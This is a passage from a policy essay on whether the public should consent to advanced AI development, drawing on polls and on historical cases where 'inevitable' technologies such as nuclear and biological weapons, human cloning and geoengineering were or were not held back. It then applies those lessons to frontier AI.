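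These are good reasons to keep designs secret and to let officials act quickly in an emergency, but much weaker reasons to exclude the public from the decision whether to build something at all. Truman's advisers debated the hydrogen bomb for about four months, and the United States took almost three more years to test one. AI companies plan data centres years ahead. A few months of public debate would have been a workable delay in both cases.

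The main argument for consent is that everyone would bear the risk. Kemp says that Amodei puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 25%. Amodei's actual phrase was that things could go "really, really badly", which is vaguer, but such an estimate would be alarming from the head of any company. If he is close to right, he and his rivals are taking a large risk with the lives of people who have had no say. Kemp also cites research that found more democratic states recover better from natural disasters, though this may be partly because they tend to be richer.

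In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens spend a year on a difficult issue and then announce their decision. This is an answer to guardians who say that most voters have no time to study AI. Kemp's juries are a similar idea. France tried something like it in 2019 and 2020, when 150 randomly chosen people drew up 149 proposals on climate change, showing that ordinary people could do the work. But they had no power to make anyone act on the proposals, and the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them, even though President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter".

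### What polls on AI can show

Polls are a poor substitute for that kind of deliberation, but they show whether the public wants speed. In spring 2025, Gallup gave about 3,100 Americans a choice between two policies. Eighty percent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in this result, since Eric Schmidt founded it to help the United States compete with China.

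That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is provably safe and controllable. Only 5% preferred fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines these two positions, and few respondents would have wanted to endorse unsafe AI. Softer wording would probably have produced a smaller majority, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

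After the midterm elections of November 2026, Lau and colleagues reported an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They take this as a mandate to address AI policy. It may be one, but the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence.

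Neither Gallup's question nor the institute's main finding specifies what China would do in the meantime. The answers are good evidence that Americans would prefer a careful world to a reckless one, but people would have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. A pollster would have to ask Americans directly whether they would accept American restraint while China kept building, and what they would want if China agreed to stop.

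## When "inevitable" technologies were held back, and when they were not

If someone always builds a technology once it becomes feasible, voters can't prevent it and can decide only whether their country is among the first to build it. There are three serious arguments that someone always will, all better than the slogans that companies and politicians use.

### The best case for inevitability

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, Robert Merton had found 261 such cases by 1961. He also observed that several people had independently noticed this pattern.

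If inventors are this easy to replace, it makes very little difference when one of them holds back. But the economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, not how common it is, because they don't come from a full survey of ideas.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled discovery as 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 264 apples will have more than one hand on them, 368 will have exactly one, and 368 will have none. The model's predicted numbers of double and triple discoveries were close to those in Merton's list. If the model is right, a world with plenty of multiple discoveries could still leave more than a third of the available ideas untouched. With 3,000 people reaching, only about 50 apples would be left.

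In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Claiming that a technology is inevitable can therefore make it more likely by attracting investigators, although the claim can't supply the knowledge they need.

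In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly offers two more kinds of evidence. Some trends, such as Moore's law, continue despite attempts to shift them, and separate continents developed technologies in the same order. Moore's law is a poor example, since chip makers kept it regular partly by planning around it. The evidence from separate continents is better, because ancient Mexicans could not have copied farming or writing from the Middle East. But the results still differed, since Mexicans put wheels on small clay animals and, as far as archaeologists can tell, never built a cart.

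The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a different mechanism in 2015. People may choose freely among technologies, but countries and companies that choose weaker ones tend to lose wars and markets, or copy the winners. Over long periods, military and economic competition determines which technologies remain. Japan fits this theory well. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

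Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) makes the boldest version of the inevitability claim. His "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. He reasons that general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. He accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might never develop one that they could.

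| Argument | Will the technology arrive? | When? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple invention | Yes, if the knowledge exists and enough people are looking | Soon after both are true | Often similar, because inventors start from the same knowledge |
| Competition (Dafoe) | Yes, if it helps to win wars or markets | Sooner where rivalry is intense | Whichever version competes best |
| Completion (Bostrom) | Yes, unless research stops | No date | Any form that provides the capability |

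Bostrom also leaves open the order in which capabilities arrive and whether anyone will use them. Because his conjecture has no deadline, a technology that people avoided for 500 years would not count against it. The conjecture therefore does not support the claim that a rival will build superintelligence within ten years. Dafoe's argument supports that claim only if superintelligence would give its builder a competitive advantage.

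Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people worried about AI often treat any economic pressure as unlimited and any temporary delay as worthless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she gives penicillin as an example of how weak the pressure can be. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

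### Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear states

Dafoe's theory should fit nuclear weapons well, since few technologies have had more military value. During his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that "10, 15, or 20 nations" would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). China became the fifth country with nuclear weapons when it tested its first bomb in October 1964.

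Kennedy made his better-known forecast on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He replied that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" but that he still hoped, according to the transcript in HistoryCentral's *Press Conference March 21, 1963*. He feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, and then mentioned the possibility of 25 at some point in the 1970s.

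Kennedy did not claim that the outcome he forecast was inevitable. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes the forecast with its condition, "unless we are successful". *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) replaces those words with an ellipsis, which makes Kennedy sound more fatalistic than he was.

By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built one without a known test. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates that states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If nine of these produced today's arsenals, about three quarters did not lead to a lasting arsenal.

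States stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for different reasons. Sweden had the scientists and reactors to build a bomb, but many Swedes opposed it, and military planners came to doubt that it was worth the money. Argentina and Brazil, which worried mainly about each other, opened their nuclear sites to joint inspection in 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme.

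American allies had a substitute for their own nuclear weapons, because the United States promised to defend them. It could also threaten to withdraw that protection, and in the 1970s it used this kind of pressure to stop South Korea from buying a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. States without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear-armed states to negotiate disarmament. The treaty suits an assurance game, since a country that would rather not build a bomb can join and see its neighbours inspected too. It did much less to restrain countries that badly wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left.

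Kennedy's warning probably helped to prevent what it predicted, but not by much on its own. It expressed a fear that he and his successors acted on. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests above ground, and after the Chinese test President Johnson appointed a committee on proliferation, which urged him to make stopping it a much higher priority. However, Ireland had been proposing a non-proliferation agreement at the United Nations since 1958, so the idea didn't depend on Kennedy. His forecast was also likely to be too high whatever he did, because the number of countries that could build a bomb is a poor guide to how many would. Sweden's doubts about building one had begun before he spoke.

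### Biological weapons: one side stopped and the other didn't

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He didn't ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that a single aircraft could spread germs over a very large area. But the weapons depended on the weather and took days to work, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

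Nixon's advisers also saw that germ weapons could be cheap. If the United States showed that the weapons worked, much poorer countries could copy them, and America would have spent money making itself less safe. In effect, the advisers rejected R4, the premise that our building a technology doesn't make others build it.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one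 of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

So anyone who claimed in 1969 that the Soviet Union would build biological weapons whatever America did would have been right. Yet the United States probably lost nothing by stopping. An American stockpile would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, and the United States did not restart its programme when it learned of the Soviet one. Refraining was better for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, so this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

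A false claim about a rival may have contributed to the Soviet expansion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. He thought this could have encouraged the Soviet decision to expand. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s and might have expanded its programme anyway, but some Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped.

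### Nuclear digging, human cloning and other cases

From the late 1950s, the United States tried to use nuclear explosions for construction and mining. Edward Teller wanted to use them to dig a harbour in Alaska, and engineers studied a second Panama canal. The United States set off 27 such explosions and the Soviet Union more than 120. One American explosion released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to sell it. Americans living nearby objected, the 1963 test ban treaty forbade fallout across borders, and companies found cheaper ways of fracturing rock. China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions in the 1996 comprehensive test ban but dropped the demand late in the negotiations. Giving up these explosions was only partly an act of restraint, because the technology had mostly failed to make money.

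Human reproductive cloning looks more like a technology people could have had and refused. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, although the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human. Grace points out that countries have also barely pursued human genetic alteration, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement not to. When a Chinese scientist altered the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

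Few people want human cloning, however. Most people who can't have children would rather use ordinary fertility treatment than clone one parent. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the two monkeys came from 79 embryos implanted in 21 females. A government that wanted clones of its best scientists would have to wait a generation for them and could not be sure of the result.

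Geoengineering could be far more valuable. One method would scatter particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. Harvard scientists planned a trial called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would have released at most a couple of kilograms of chalk-like dust. In 2021 they proposed to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended against the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

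The opposition partly sustained itself, because critics said nobody had shown the method to be safe and then opposed the experiments that could have tested it. But the restraint has already weakened. Korzekwa notes that after a prominent scientist broke an earlier taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. In 2025 a company called Stardust raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles.

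Scientists have called for restraint on mirror life before anyone can build it. The molecules in living cells are almost all of one "handedness", and a mirror bacterium would have molecules of the opposite kind. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and advised against creating one unless research showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought that building one was at least a decade away, so as of 2026 scientists have given up very little by holding back. The restraint rests mostly on the promises of scientists and funders, since no treaty deals specifically with mirror life. It will be harder to maintain if a mirror cell is nearly within reach and some laboratory has a valuable use for it.

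### Counting the technologies that nobody built

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more study. They include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet, and Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks the true number is higher, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones governments only planned, and many plans probably never entered a public archive.

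In one of his cases, a self-fulfilling belief held back a technology. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

But a list of cases chosen because they show restraint can't show how often restraint works, because it doesn't give the total from which the cases came. Lists of multiple inventions have the same weakness. Maas's list also mixes very different things. Weavers got the flying shuttle only in 1733, thousands of years after they could have used it, but nobody had decided to do without it. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, though the batteries of the time would have been a serious handicap anyway. He also includes the American military's failed attempt to build thinking machines in the 1980s.

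AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter standard, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly affect other people. By early 2023 the group had studied geoengineering, nuclear power and "challenge trials", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several without such trials. Grace adds that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

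These cases counter the objection that people give up only what they don't want. They also show that restraint can be a mistake, since delaying a useful vaccine kills people. Korzekwa acknowledges their main weakness, which is that no single company could have collected most of the enormous gains to society. A drug company that sold its vaccine a month earlier would have earned far less than the extra month was worth to the public. The gain that someone actually passed up might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

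Maas warns that after a government abandons a weapon, people tend to assume it was never practical, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it. That assumption rules out any counterexample to inevitability, since every case of restraint would count as proof that the technology was worthless. It is fairer to judge each case by what the decision-makers believed at the time. By that test, the United States showed restraint in abandoning biological weapons, because its officials knew the weapons worked, whereas those who abandoned nuclear gas wells knew that nobody would buy the gas.

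Another bias arises because a technology counts as "restrained" only until somebody builds it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone clones a person. The chance that nobody does so is about 55% over 30 years but less than 2% over 200 years. Three decades without a known human clone are good evidence that the yearly chance is below 10%, since a 10% yearly chance would leave only a 4% chance of going that long without one, but we can't tell from them whether the yearly chance is small or zero. Bostrom could therefore be right about the distant future even if everyone who predicted a human clone by 2010 was wrong.

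### What separates success from failure

| Technology | Cost | Can others detect it? | Capable builders | Military value | Substitutes | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Often, from the fuel plants | Dozens of states | Very high | An ally's protection | Nine states have them |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High | Yes, but only once tested | Two or three states | High | Large atomic bombs | Both superpowers had one by 1955 |
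| Biological weapons | Low | Hardly | Many states | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | America stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear digging | Moderate | Yes | Nuclear powers | Low | Ordinary engineering | Abandoned |
| Human cloning | Low | Not at first | Many laboratories | Very low | Fertility treatment | No confirmed case |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for its effect | Yes, on a large scale | Many states, some companies | Low | Cutting emissions | Research and small releases |
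| Mirror life | Unknown | Hardly | None yet | Unclear | Ordinary biotechnology | Voluntary restraint |

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and many of the entries in the table are rough judgements. But military value seems to matter most. Restraint has held best where the technology had little military use, as Dafoe's theory predicts. The hydrogen bomb had the fewest capable builders of any weapon in the table, and two of them still built it because each feared the other's bomb.

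When a technology has high military value, restraint depends more on detection and substitutes. A government that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. This gives other governments years to offer it protection, threaten sanctions or bomb the plants. A biological weapons program needs little that a vaccine factory doesn't have, so outsiders can easily miss it.

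Restraint can last even when a technology is cheap if few people want the product, as with cloning. When demand is strong, a low price makes restraint harder to maintain because it increases the number of builders who must all hold back. If each capable builder has a 0.5% chance per year of breaking a ban, the chance that the ban lasts twenty years is about 61% with five builders and less than 1% with fifty.

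Social norms can reinforce any of these conditions. Korzekwa thinks that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked both a fine and doctors refusing to deal with it again. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Norms are strongest when everyone can see what would break them, and it is easier to tell whether someone has built a reactor than whether someone has built a dangerous AI system.

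### Applying the conditions to frontier AI

Cost and the number of builders currently favour restraint in developing the most capable AI systems. Only a handful of companies in the United States and China can train such systems, and they depend on advanced chips, which, like enriched uranium, very few facilities can make. Detection is harder because, as Korzekwa points out, a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

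AI's military usefulness makes it harder to hold back. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to any one weapon. Governments have banned particular weapons, but no great power has given up a technology as widely useful as the engine. A ban on superintelligence alone would not require them to give up AI as a whole.

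Grace makes a stronger argument for that narrower ban. If a kind of AI would probably destroy the people who built it, it is worthless to them, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. People already avoid many useless activities without a treaty, and her examples of global coordination include "not eating sand". But, as she recognises, the builders may be wrong about the danger, or may think a chance at scientific glory is worth the risk to everyone else. Unlike an unfinished hydrogen bomb, each step towards the dangerous system can also make money for AI companies.

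Maas is cautious about AI partly for that reason. In the cases he studied, a government or company was more likely to stop on its own initiative when a project would take many years with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these features were absent or weaker in AI, and the first two still are. Americans have since become more worried about AI, but the companies that called for a slower pace in 2026 were already selling it to millions of customers.

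Some of those customers may not need superintelligence, because existing and specialised AI systems could provide many of the promised benefits, such as help with designing drugs. These systems are better substitutes than people who cite those benefits usually assume, but they are much less useful to a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, change most of these conditions. The company that releases one has already paid for the training, so the next user needs only enough computing power to run or adapt it. Thousands of people can do that on rented machines, and satellites would not detect it. They can also remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop existing technology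 from spreading, because copiers have a working design and know that it is useful. But open-weight models that are not dangerous give people and companies another substitute for more powerful ones.

Falling costs have a slower effect, even if nobody releases a model. In 2024 researchers associated with Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years, even without better chips. Universities and criminal gangs could then afford it. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would have to lower its limit repeatedly. A moratorium on research into better algorithms might slow this, but compliance would be much harder to check.

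The standard of success might also have to be higher for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is an achievement, because the danger grows with the number of governments that could start a nuclear war. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, as Korzekwa warns, limiting AI to nine builders would not be enough.

A ban on more capable systems could therefore work for some years while the number of builders is small, but it would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Safety researchers would need to use those years to learn how to control more capable systems. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a serious effort to restrain AI's capabilities but rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up their technical work to campaign for it.
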